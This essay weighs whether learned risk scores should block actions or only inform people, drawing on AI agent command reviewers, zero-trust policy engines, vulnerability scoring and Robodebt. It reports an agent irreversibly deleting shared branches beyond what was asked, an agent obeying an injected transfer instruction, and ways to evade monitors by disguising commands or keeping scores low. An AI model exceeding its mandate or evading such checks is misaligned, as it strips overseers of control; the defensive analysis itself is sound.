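# Should Learned Risk Scores Decide What an Enforcement System Blocks, or Only Inform the People Who Decide?

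## What a risk score is, and the roles it can play in enforcement

A risk score is a number for how likely or how serious a bad outcome is for one event, person or action. Banks compute one for each card payment, login systems for each sign-in, security teams for each known flaw in their software, some welfare agencies for each claimant, and gig-work platforms for each worker's account. The newest users are companies that build AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by running commands on a computer. A second model often scores the risk of a command before it runs.

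People disagree about how an enforcement system should use a risk score. The system can record the score in a log that people may not read for weeks, or it can use the score to stop a payment, lock an account or refuse a command with no person involved. Several other arrangements lie between these, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them all as the same.

### One command and what its score can do

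*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post by Anthropic about its coding agent, describes an incident that works well as a running example. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of code, and they can exist on the user's machine, on a server shared with colleagues, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches, and the deletion was irreversible.

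Suppose a model gives this command a risk score of 70 out of 100. If the system only logs the score, the command still runs and deletes the branches. The score can later help someone investigate the deletion or measure how often such incidents happen. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) used scores this way. A model graded past sessions for harm on a scale from 0 (a fully reversible action on local files) through 7 (deleting rows from a production database) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code). Anthropic used the grades to compare two ways of approving commands, not to block them.

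The score can also set the order of an analyst's queue. The command still runs, but an analyst reviews the one scored 70 before those scored in the 40s, and may restore the branches from a copy that same afternoon. In this design the score doesn't allow or deny any command, but if the queue is too long to finish in a working day, the score determines which cases are never opened.

A high score can also trigger an extra check. The command waits while a slower, more thorough model examines it, or while the user proves their identity again. If the check passes, the command goes ahead. A stricter response is to hold the command until a person approves it. Designs in which a person must approve or make the decision before it takes effect are called *human-in-the-loop*. The user would see the proposed deletion, notice that it affects the shared server, and refuse.

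Finally, the system can block the command because of the score alone. The agent receives a refusal and tries another approach, perhaps deleting only the local branches. Letting the score decide whether an action goes ahead, without a person, is called *gating*. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started with a model in this role. A softer refusal is also possible. The policy language of Cohorte AI, a maker of agent software, can let an event through after removing personal data from it, as well as log it, ask for approval or block it.

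A risk score gates a command whether it blocks the command or lets it run without human review, so a score of 20 that allows a command is as much a decision as a score of 70 that stops one. This makes a hold hard to classify, because it uses the score in two roles. Above the *threshold*, the score at which the system's response changes, the score is *advisory*, meaning that it informs a person who then decides. Below the threshold, the score gates, because every command there runs without review.

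A system can compare one risk score against several thresholds. Ascend's *Risk Levels Reference*, which documents a product for controlling agents, gives three for a supervised agent. An action that scores below 30 passes automatically, one that scores above 70 needs an extra proof of identity, and 80 is the highest score permitted. The action in the worked example scores 65 and goes to review.

### Three distinctions inside "scores versus rules"

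A verdict can come from a trained model or from human authors, take the form of a number or a list of conditions, and either decide the outcome or only inform the people who decide. These three properties vary independently, but people often conflate them by framing the dispute as scores against rules.

Risk scores differ in origin. A *learned score* is a risk score, or a yes-or-no verdict, that comes from a model fitted to data. A *hand-weighted score* comes from a fixed formula whose weights people chose. Ascend's score of 65 is hand-weighted. Its calculation starts from a base of 5.0 on the ten-point scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard formula for rating software flaws, and adds 15 points for context.

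When a language model reviews commands, its verdict depends on learned judgement, even though people wrote the rules it applies. Claude Code's reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, receives more than twenty block rules in ordinary prose, including rules against mass deletion and against sending internal data outside the company. The model judges whether a command falls under those rules and whether the user's request authorised it. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which documents a similar reviewer for the coding agent Codex, warns that the reviewer is not a deterministic guarantee.

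Instead of a score, a system can use a *deterministic policy*, a set of written conditions that always gives the same verdict for the same inputs. "Deny any command that deletes a branch on the server" is one example. Claude Code also has rules of this kind. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match. The program enforces these rules, and the model cannot override them by argument. The drawback is that they are blunt. The branch rule would block the deletion even if the user had named three dead branches on the server and asked for their removal. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite choice in the Codex reviewer, a design that "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

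The most important distinction for enforcement is power, meaning whether a judgment decides the outcome or only informs the decision. Origin and form don't determine this. A learned verdict can decide, as Claude Code's classifier does, or inform, as Anthropic's harm grades do. Written conditions usually decide, but a rule that only logs matching events for later review informs. A rule can also take a risk level as its input. ai-tool-guard's *Preset Policies*, from another software library for controlling agents, include a default policy that allows low-risk actions, requires approval for medium-risk ones and denies the rest. If a developer assigned the level when registering the tool, the whole process is deterministic. If a model assigns the level at run time, the rule is still fixed, but the same command may get a different level tomorrow, and the learned score is in effect deciding.

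Real systems combine these pieces, so whether the score or the rules decide depends on the action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first checks a command against the user's written rules, then approves read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, and sends what remains to the classifier. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a fixed boundary on which files and networks the agent can reach, and the reviewer judges only requests to cross it. Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

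### NIST's two kinds of trust algorithm

The best-known official statement of the contrast between numbers and conditions is in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The paper describes a style of network security that grants no one access merely for being inside the company's network. A component called the policy engine grants or denies requests for access to a resource, using information about the person, the device, the resource and current threats. The process it uses to decide is called the *trust algorithm*.

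A criteria-based trust algorithm grants access to a resource only if the request meets every condition set for that resource. A score-based algorithm computes a confidence level from the values of all data sources, using weights the enterprise sets, and grants access if the result exceeds the resource's threshold. Otherwise it denies the request or reduces the privileges, for instance by letting someone read a file but not change it. NIST's score measures confidence, so unlike a high risk score, a high score favors granting access.

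Unlike a criteria-based algorithm, a score lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose an enterprise gives 40 points for a second login factor, 30 for a fully updated laptop and 30 for a familiar location, and sets the threshold for the payroll files at 60. An employee with the second factor and a familiar location but an outdated laptop scores 70 and gets in. A criteria-based algorithm that requires all three conditions refuses her. Letting her in is sensible if the outdated laptop adds little risk, but it is a security hole if the laptop is what an attacker would exploit. The weights have to reflect that judgment in advance for every combination of conditions.

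Both of NIST's algorithms produce decisions, so the document doesn't support the view that scores should only inform the people who decide. A score-based algorithm also doesn't have to be learned, since people can set all of its weights.

Rose and colleagues also distinguish singular algorithms, which judge each request alone, from contextual ones, which consider recent history. In their example, a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. A contextual algorithm may raise an alert when the count passes 100, while a singular one may not flag any of the requests. An accountant trying to reach the financial system in the middle of the night from an unrecognised location may also trigger an alert and have to meet a stricter standard of proof. So even within this scheme, the response can be an alert, an extra check or a denial.

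They lean towards algorithms that are both contextual and score-based, arguing that a score adapts to changing circumstances faster than policies that administrators edit by hand. They also warn that written criteria, like the weights behind a score, need a period of tuning, during which misconfiguration will block legitimate requests.

### Verdicts and severity levels as scores in disguise

A model's yes-or-no verdict also depends on a score and a threshold. The first stage of Claude Code's classifier, for example, answers with a single word. A language model produces a word by assigning a probability to every candidate, so the classifier has a probability for "yes", and picking the likelier of "yes" and "no" amounts to applying a threshold of one half.

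Engineers can move that threshold by rewording the instruction instead of changing a number. Anthropic tells the first stage to err on the side of blocking. In the company's tests, that stage blocked 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. A second stage re-examines whatever the first flagged, using the same input except for a final instruction that asks for careful reasoning. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The added reasoning probably explains part of the change, so this is not purely a shift in threshold. But a higher threshold also produces fewer false blocks and more misses, and someone at Anthropic had to decide how many more misses to accept in return for fewer false blocks.

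An early version of OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, introduced in the code change *Add guardian approval MVP*, automatically approved a request only when its risk score was below 80. A later version reports a *severity level*, a ranked label such as low, high or critical. In *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, Vaughan (2026) gives the example of a command that would add the agent's account to a group with administrator rights. The reviewer's output for this command consists of a risk level (high), an estimate of how far the user authorised the action (low), a verdict (denied) and a sentence of explanation for the audit log.

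Most severity levels are made by dividing a risk score into bands. Ascend, for example, labels a score of 65 "medium". This loses information because two events at opposite ends of a band get the same label, while two events one point apart may get different labels and be treated differently. When a model chooses the label directly, as the Codex reviewer does, the cut-off isn't visible, but there is still some point at which "medium" becomes "high".

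Risk labels can determine what a system blocks, just as numeric scores can. In OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions may proceed where policy allows, high-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user and no matching deny rule, and critical-risk actions are blocked outright. In Cohorte AI's policy language, by contrast, a rule's severity only determines the order in which rules fire, and the response is a separate setting.

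### Error rates, and why most blocks can be wrong

A system that blocks can make two kinds of mistakes. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it blocks or flags. The *false-negative rate*, or miss rate, is the share of harmful cases that it lets through. For a given model, moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

The probability that a block was right is the system's *precision*, the share of blocked cases that were in fact harmful. Precision depends on both error rates and on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful.

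Anthropic measured a 0.4% false-positive rate and a 17% miss rate for Claude Code's classifier. If a system with those rates handled a million events a day, 100 of them harmful (both counts are invented for illustration), it would block 83 of the harmful events and miss 17. It would also block 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless events, or about 4,000. Of the day's roughly 4,083 blocks, 83 would be correct, a precision of about 2%.

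In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The result of this formula depends mostly on the base rate, which is how common harm is. In the table, both error rates stay fixed and only the base rate changes.

| Harmful events per million | Correct blocks | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |
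| 1,000 | 830 | about 4,000 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | about 3,960 | 68% |
| 500,000 | 415,000 | 2,000 | 99.5% |

The bottom row resembles a laboratory test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. A developer could truthfully report that 99.5% of the model's blocks in such a test were correct, while a customer with 100 harmful events in a million could install the same model and find that 98% of its blocks were mistakes. For even half of that customer's blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 250 to roughly one in 12,000.

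A setting that blocks more readily lowers precision further. With the error rates of the first stage alone, the system would catch about ten more of the 100 harmful events but block about 81,000 more harmless ones.

A score with 2% precision can still be useful. The 4,083 flagged events include 83 of the 100 harmful ones, so an analyst can find most of the harm by reviewing about 1/245 of the original million events. The flags give an investigator strong leads, but they don't justify locking 4,083 people out of their accounts. If a block only makes a program try again, blocking based on the score may be acceptable.

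Readers of published rates also need to know the denominator. With the same seven denials, the Codex figures above give an approval rate of about 99% if the denominator is the 720 reviewed requests, and 99.93% if it is all 10,000 actions. An approval rate also does not measure how many of the approvals and denials were correct.

The last basic measure is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 commands a 70% chance of harm, about 70 of them will turn out to be harmful. A score can rank cases perfectly without being calibrated. For example, halving all of a calibrated model's probabilities makes them wrong but keeps the order the same. The order is enough for an analyst's queue, but a threshold that stands for a particular level of risk also needs calibration. Someone who considers a missed harm 99 times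 as bad as a false block should block whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1%. If only one in 10,000 of the commands the model scores at 1% is harmful, applying that threshold to the model's scores will block commands that should be allowed.

Many scores are not presented as probabilities. In the early Codex reviewer, a score of 80 did not imply that 80 in 100 such commands would do harm. A bare verdict cannot be checked for calibration either. Vaughan (2026), in *RADAR at Meta*, criticises the reviewer's later version on this point, because it approves or rejects without reporting a confidence score that an organisation could calibrate and use to set its own thresholds.

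### Four positions

People hold four views on the role learned scores should play in enforcement. The first is that explicit written rules should allow and deny, and scores should only inform. The second is that the score should allow and deny without waiting for a person. The third is that a person should make the decision, with the score available to them. The fourth is that rules should settle what people can state exactly in advance, scores should settle the clear cases at either end of the scale, and people should decide the cases in the *review band*, the range of scores between two thresholds.

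## The case for written rules that decide and scores that only inform

People who want written rules alone to decide what an enforcement system blocks have four requirements. Users should be able to predict what the system will block, and its owners should be able to check the system before they switch it on. Auditors should be able to reproduce any verdict later, and no one should be able to change a verdict through persuasion. They argue that written rules can meet all four requirements and learned scores cannot. Scores can still help investigators decide where to look and help rule authors find what they have missed.

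The rule "deny any command that deletes a branch on the server" would stop the agent that set out to delete branches on a shared server. A developer who has read the rule knows in advance that the deletion will fail. A reviewer can work out which commands it covers, including ones nobody has issued yet. An auditor with the logged command and the right version of the rule can rerun the check a year later and get the same denial. The agent can't change the result by explaining that the branches are stale and the user would surely approve, because the rule doesn't take explanations as input.

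Learned scores are hardest to defend on the question of whether people can check them in advance. Testers can run a model on a million commands to estimate its error rate on similar ones, but neither that test nor the model's weights will show them which harmless command will score 90 tomorrow. Another problem, mainly for language models, is that the text they review can be written to sway their scores. Some of it comes from the agent under review or from a web page that an attacker wrote. Designers can withhold the agent's explanations, but the model still has to read the command, which can contain persuasive text too.

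The claim that written rules are more reproducible than scores is weaker, because a fraud model with frozen weights gives the same score every time for the same inputs. Language models are harder to rerun exactly, since many services sample their output at random and vendors replace old models, but an organisation that keeps its own copy can avoid most of these problems. Predictability is also a matter of degree, since a user facing thousands of lines of rules may not foresee a denial any better than a user facing a score. So the main reasons to let written rules decide are that they can be checked in advance and are harder to sway by persuasion.

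### The reference monitor and the limits of run-time enforcement

The demand for a mechanism that people can check in full goes back at least to James Anderson's 1972 *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. Anderson wrote it for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The study describes a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or device against a record of who may do what. It sets three requirements for a working version: programs cannot bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

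A short list of deny rules can meet the size requirement, unlike a model with billions of weights. It makes little sense to leave the model out of what has to be checked, because its output settles the verdict. This holds even if a designer argues that the monitor is only the few, easily verified lines of code that compare the model's score with a threshold.

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) addresses the different question of which policies a monitor can enforce at all. Schneider considered monitors that watch a program one step at a time and stop it when the next step would break the policy. He proved that they can enforce only *safety properties*. These policies forbid some bad event, and every violation happens at a definite step and nothing later can undo it.

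One of his examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a certain file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read the file and, if it has, stop the program at the next attempt to send. But no monitor of this kind can enforce "every request eventually gets an answer", because at any moment the answer may still be on its way. Nor can it enforce "an outsider learns nothing about the secret from the output", because that would require comparing this run with the runs that would have happened had the secret been different, and the monitor observes only one run.

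However, Schneider's theorem gives no reason to prefer rules over scores. "Never run a command that this model scores above 70" is also a safety property, as long as the model computes its score from what has happened so far. The theorem helps designers see which goals no run-time check can guarantee, whoever or whatever makes the judgment.

### Policy engines for AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 apply the reference monitor to AI agents by placing a policy engine like NIST's between the agent and its tools. The engine checks each tool call, such as a database query or an outgoing email, against written policies before the call runs.

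Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that checking each call separately isn't enough. Reading a customer database is ordinary work for an agent, and so is emailing someone outside the company, but an agent that does the first and then the second may be leaking data. Schneider's file-and-message example is similar. The policies in Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy's framework therefore take four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the step it proposes, and a record that all of the organisation's agents share. One policy blocks a high-risk agent from any external action until its history includes a human approval. Another keeps an agent that has seen one side of a confidential deal away from the other side. That policy needs the shared record because the agent may have received the information from another agent. In practice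 the engine keeps a short summary of the history, such as the highest sensitivity level of the data so far and whether a person has approved anything, so it doesn't have to reread everything at every step.

Kaptein and colleagues require every policy to be deterministic. They argue that nobody could verify an audit log if the same history could produce different decisions on different runs. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It illustrates the framework with the product of Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with.

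Requiring determinism does not keep scores out, though. Each policy in the framework returns a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the proposed step violates it. Six of the eight example policies return only 0 or 1, which makes them ordinary rules. The other two return values in between. The policy against data leaks, for instance, divides the highest sensitivity level the agent has touched by the top of the scale, so an agent that has read level 3 data on a five-level scale gets 0.6 when it tries to send something out. The engine then combines the results:

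combined score = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Five policies that each return 0.2 produce a combined score of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. The engine may then block an action that no single policy would have stopped, as Kaptein and colleagues themselves point out. The combined score is a real probability only if the individual numbers are calibrated and the violations are independent. In Kyvvu's product the numbers are severity ratings that nobody has yet calibrated, so an auditor could reproduce the 0.67 exactly without learning how likely a violation was.

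Some requirements don't belong in a run-time rule. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives six tests for identifying those that do. A requirement suits run-time enforcement if the harm must be prevented before the action, a machine can observe the relevant facts beforehand, someone can state the condition precisely, applying it takes little social or ethical judgment, mistakes are hard to undo, and a log can show clearly what the control did.

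Koch applies the tests to an agent that buys supplies for a company. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" passes easily, because the engine can look up the vendor before the order goes out. "Purchases above €5,000 need human approval" also passes easily. "Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" fails, because turning fairness into a condition that a program can check before each ranking would change what fairness means. Koch assigns that requirement to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. The tests are rules of thumb, and Koch has not tried them on deployed agents.

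The rule against deleting branches on the server passes most of these tests, but only because it blocks every such deletion, regardless of what the user meant. The argument that rules should decide is therefore most convincing when it covers only what people can state exactly. Everything else would go to a person or a later audit, with scores used to help find the cases that matter.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives a score this advisory role. AgentRiskBOM is an inventory of what an agent can do, covering its tools, credentials, memory and approval requirements. A fixed formula turns six inputs, including the agent's autonomy and the sensitivity of its data, into a score out of 100. Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents with this formula and again with a second one that used different weights. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 means identical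 order). But the two formulas gave the same risk label, out of five possible labels, to only six of the 13 agents (46%).

They conclude that the score is useful for triage and for noticing changes, but should not serve as an automated certification. The choice of formula matters little to a security team that uses the score to decide which agent to review first, but a company that bars every agent labelled "High" could bar different agents depending on the formula. The formulas disagree because they cut a number into bands when nobody has established where the cuts should fall. Machine learning isn't the cause, since people chose the weights in both formulas.

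The inventory also supports a check that uses no score, in which a program compares two versions and lists what changed, such as a removed approval requirement or a new tool that can delete files. The program found all 33 changes that Dutta and Moharir had planted, though the test was easy because every planted change altered a field that the program compares. A company could still safely base a written rule on this comparison, such as "no release may remove an approval requirement without sign-off".

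### When a fixed formula decides

The hardest case for this position is a score that decides and yet seems to meet all four demands. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, describes a system that adds up points for each request an agent makes and uses the total to approve or deny it. No learned model takes part in the decision. The published examples of points include these:

| Feature of the request | Points |
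|---|---|
| Reading data | 0 |
| Making a payment | 35 |
| Sensitive resource | 15 |
| Restricted resource | 45 |
| Request from outside the company network | 20 |
| Request outside working hours | 15 |
| Recent denial | 20 |

The total score cannot exceed 100. For an agent with standard autonomy, the system approves a request that scores 39 or less, sends one that scores between 40 and 69 to a person, and denies anything higher. A payment from a sensitive account scores 50 and goes to a person. The same payment from a restricted account scores 80, so the system denies it. Reading a restricted file from the office during the day scores 45, while reading it from elsewhere at night scores 80.

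The system also adds points for repetition. In one test, an agent made 500 transfer requests, each scoring 35 on its own. The formula approved all 500 when it had no memory of earlier requests, but with memory it approved two, then began referring requests to a person and finally denied them.

Persuasion had no effect on the formula in a small test with a real language model. Fernandez hid an instruction to transfer money in the results of a weather query. The agent obeyed it twice, and both transfers scored 80 and were denied. The agent then attempted a legitimate $50 transfer to the user's savings, which also scored 80 because the score depends on the type of action and the class of account, not on the amount or the recipient. This third denial locked the agent out for five minutes. As Fernandez notes, the test labelled every account as restricted, whereas a real deployment would probably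 label a savings account as sensitive and send the transfer to a person. The incident still shows how much the formula's decisions depend on labels that someone assigned beforehand.

Someone who objects to machine learning has no reason to reject this system. Each factor takes a few fixed values, so an engineer could expand the formula into a long table of conditions and verdicts. The system is a deterministic policy that uses addition. On this view, the objection applies to judgments that are learned rather than written, whether or not they involve a number.

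A critic of numeric scores will ask why a payment is worth 35 points, when at 40 every payment would go to a person. Fernandez calls the thresholds engineering choices and tested them by raising and lowering them by up to ten points on 20 constructed requests. No request that the default settings approved became a denial, which he takes as support for the defaults. But the test uses the default verdicts as the correct answers, so it cannot reveal a request that the defaults should have denied.

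Checking a system in advance has a similar limit. Fernandez used a model checker, a program that explores the states a simplified version of a system can reach. The largest run covered about 4.3 billion states before the disk filled up, and it found no violation of the safety conditions, one of which is that an approved request never scores above 39. This is good evidence that the simplified system follows its own rule, but not that 39 is the right threshold. Model checking can't show that written conditions are the right ones either, but people can argue about "payments from restricted accounts need approval" more easily than about 35 plus 45.

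Publishing the formula helps attackers as well as auditors. In another test, Fernandez played an attacker who knew all the weights and made 20 requests that each scored 0, and the system approved them all. The test shows that an attacker can keep the score from ever rising, but it doesn't show a harmful action getting through, since the requests only read public data. Fernandez's remedy is an alarm that goes off when the share of requests denied or referred to a person drops sharply.

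### The same dispute over software flaws

Security teams have had a similar argument about how to decide which software flaws to fix first, because researchers publish far more each year than most organisations can fix promptly.

For a long time the usual basis was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, the ten-point formula that Ascend uses as its starting point. Its hand-weighted base score depends on how an attacker would exploit the flaw (over the internet or only with physical access, for example, and with or without a login) and on the damage to the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, warns that the base score measures severity, not risk. It doesn't reflect whether attackers are using the flaw or whether the affected machine is important. Organisations still use it to make pass-or-fail decisions. Under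 the payment card industry's rules for external security scans, for example, a system generally fails if it has a flaw rated 4.0 or higher.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a learned score also maintained by FIRST, adds some of what CVSS leaves out by estimating the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Its developers fit the model to records of past attacks and publish new estimates daily. Attackers exploit only about one in twenty published flaws by common estimates, so teams that rely on severity alone spend time on many flaws that nobody will exploit. Because EPSS predicts an event, anyone can check its calibration by comparing its probabilities with what happened, which isn't possible with a fixed formula like CVSS. But EPSS gives each flaw a single worldwide estimate, so the number is the same for a hospital as for a home user.

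In 2019, Jonathan Spring, Eric Hatleback and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed dropping the numbers altogether. They objected that CVSS converts ranked categories such as "low" and "high" into numbers and then does arithmetic on them, without justifying the distances between them. A single total also hides the facts behind it and cannot reflect the needs of different organisations. Their replacement, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), is a decision tree. The version for organisations that run the affected software is based on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how badly it would affect people's safety and the organisation's work. Each path through the tree ends in an action: defer the fix, schedule it, make it ahead of schedule, or make it immediately.

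Log4Shell shows the difference. In December 2021, researchers disclosed this flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a machine by getting it to record a specially written line of text. Suppose a hospital runs Log4j on its public patient portal and on an isolated test machine that holds no patient data.

| Method | Patient portal | Isolated test machine |
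|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| EPSS | above 90% | above 90% |
| SSVC | fix immediately | fix in the next scheduled round |

CVSS and EPSS both rate the flaw, so each gives both machines the same score. In the SSVC tree, the answers about exploitation and automation are the same for both machines, but the answers about exposure and impact differ and lead to different actions. A manager who disagrees with the result can see which answer to challenge.

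SSVC still requires judgment. Two analysts may disagree about whether losing the portal for a day is a high or a very high impact, and the tree will then apply the same rules to different inputs. Someone also has to answer the tree's questions for each flaw and system, while EPSS produces its estimates with no work from the user. The learned score is still useful as information, because a high EPSS estimate gives the analyst a reason to look for reports of attacks, and the tree then uses what the analyst finds.

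### Gaps between the rules

Rule writers cannot foresee every case, so a system needs a default verdict for the ones they miss. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that compares each of an agent's actions with 170 rules and 42 patterns of risky behaviour. If nothing matches, the system allows the action by default, though an operator can change this to review. The system can also consult a language model about ambiguous cases, but only when the rules have already returned a warning or a request for review. Under the default setting, a dangerous command of a kind nobody anticipated therefore runs without the model checking it.

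Attackers can also evade rules that match text by disguising commands, even though persuasion doesn't work on such rules. The Unix command for deleting files is "rm". If an attacker stores those two letters in a variable called "r" and runs the variable, a rule that looks for "rm" at the start of a command misses it. AgentTrust undoes nine kinds of disguise before matching, and Yang reports about 93% accuracy on disguised commands.

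Yang's overall results are hard to interpret as a measure of the gaps. The system gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios that he used while developing it, and in 96.7% of 630 others. But when one of the 630 exposed a missing rule, he added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. He discloses this and doesn't present the 96.7% as performance on unseen cases. That figure mostly shows that rule authors can close a gap once they know about it.

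The standard reply is to deny access by default and grant it only where a rule permits, as Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A missing rule then causes a mistaken refusal, which the user will notice and report, instead of a harmful action that may go unnoticed.

Refusing everything unlisted works well for Koch's purchasing agent, whose legitimate actions fit on a short list, but it would make a coding agent useless, because that agent may need any of thousands of commands. Users tend to respond with allow rules that are far too broad. Some systems therefore pass whatever the rules don't cover to a learned scorer. The objection is more serious when people can list less of the legitimate activity in advance, and for general-purpose agents they can list only a small share.

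### Rules that are wrong for everyone

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a more damaging objection, because its rule covered the cases and gave the wrong answer. The government used the scheme from the mid-2010s until 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income over longer periods, often a full year. The scheme divided that income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Where the average was higher, it treated the difference as undeclared income and calculated a debt, unless the person could disprove it, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

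Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the second half. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, so the calculation shows A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits. She owed nothing, and anyone with similarly uneven income faced the same error.

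The scheme used simple division and no learned score. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on such averaging was unlawful. By then it had used averaging to claim about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

Robodebt met the four demands fairly well. Anyone who knew the formula could predict its result, officials could check it in advance, and an auditor could reproduce every debt. It was also closed to persuasion, so a truthful account of irregular work counted for little without documents to prove it.

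Defenders of written rules can reply that the fault was visible in the rule itself. A lawyer could compare one line of arithmetic with the legislation and see that they didn't match, and the royal commission that reported in 2023 found that government lawyers had given advice to that effect in 2014. A learned model trained on the same averaged incomes could have made the same mistake, and it would have been much harder to find. That is a fair point in favour of rules, but officials went ahead despite the advice. A rule that can be checked protects people only if someone checks it and has the power to stop its use. A trial on a few hundred past cases, using employers' records of what people earned each fortnight, would have exposed the error before the first letter went out.

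## The case for letting the score decide

Testing on past cases would have exposed Robodebt's error, and it is also the usual way to justify a learned score. A team runs the model on cases whose outcomes it already knows, adds up the harm the model's mistakes would have caused, and compares the total with the harm caused under the current arrangement, which may be a rule, a person or no check at all. If the model does better, some people argue that it should allow and deny by itself, because adding a slower and less accurate step after it would only make the results worse.

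### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a payment has a probability *p* of being fraudulent. Blocking it is a mistake if it is legitimate, which has probability 1 − *p*, and that mistake costs *c*_FP (FP for false positive). Allowing it is a mistake if it is fraudulent, and that costs *c*_FN (FN for false negative). The expected cost of blocking is therefore (1 − *p*)*c*_FP, and the expected cost of allowing is *p* × *c*_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

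*p* × *c*_FN > (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN)

If wrongly blocking a payment costs $5 and missing a fraud costs $100, the system should block any payment whose chance of fraud is above 5/105, or about 4.8%. At a 10% chance of fraud, blocking costs $4.50 on average and allowing costs $10, so the system should block the payment even though it is probably legitimate. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about large card payments, which a bank can be right to refuse even when they are most likely legitimate.

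The costs can also differ from one payment to the next. In Elkan's example, a bank that refuses a fraudulent payment gains $20, because the refusal may prevent further fraud. A bank that refuses a legitimate one loses $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a payment of *x* dollars, a wrong refusal therefore costs 20 + 0.02*x*, counting the lost fee, and a miss costs *x* + 20, counting the lost benefit of catching the fraud. Putting these into the formula gives a different threshold for each amount:

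| Payment | Refuse if the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|
| $10 | 40% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | 2.1% |

A payment with a 10% chance of fraud should go through at $100 but not at $1,000. Fernandez's point system ignored the amount, so it treated both payments the same.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula requires a calibrated probability, and many models don't produce one. Fraud is rare, so developers often increase its share in the training sample. Suppose half of the training payments were fraudulent, but only one in 1,000 real payments is. If the model gives a payment a 90% chance of fraud, the odds are 9 to 1 in the training sample. In real life they are 9 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.9%, well below the 4.8% threshold. Elkan proved a general version of this correction. It works only if the proportions of fraudulent and legitimate payments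 have changed since training, but what each kind looks like has not.

Even a calibrated score can be badly wrong about an individual. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) stresses that calibration controls averages. A hundred payments scored at 5% could include five certain frauds and 95 payments with no risk, and the score would still be calibrated. If wrongly blocking a payment costs $5 and missing a fraud costs $100, the cheapest way to use this score is to block all hundred, but a model that could tell the five frauds from the rest would cost much less.

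For a single fixed threshold, the score only has to put each case on the correct side. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that developers can calibrate a model at one threshold and leave its other scores very unreliable. But if the consequences of errors later change, the operator will need to move the threshold into a range where the scores are unreliable.

Someone also has to supply the costs in the formula. A bank can look up what it lost to fraud last year, but it has no record of the cost of declining a legitimate customer's card at a hotel. The formula treats both costs as known, and an error in either moves the threshold, just as an error in the model does.

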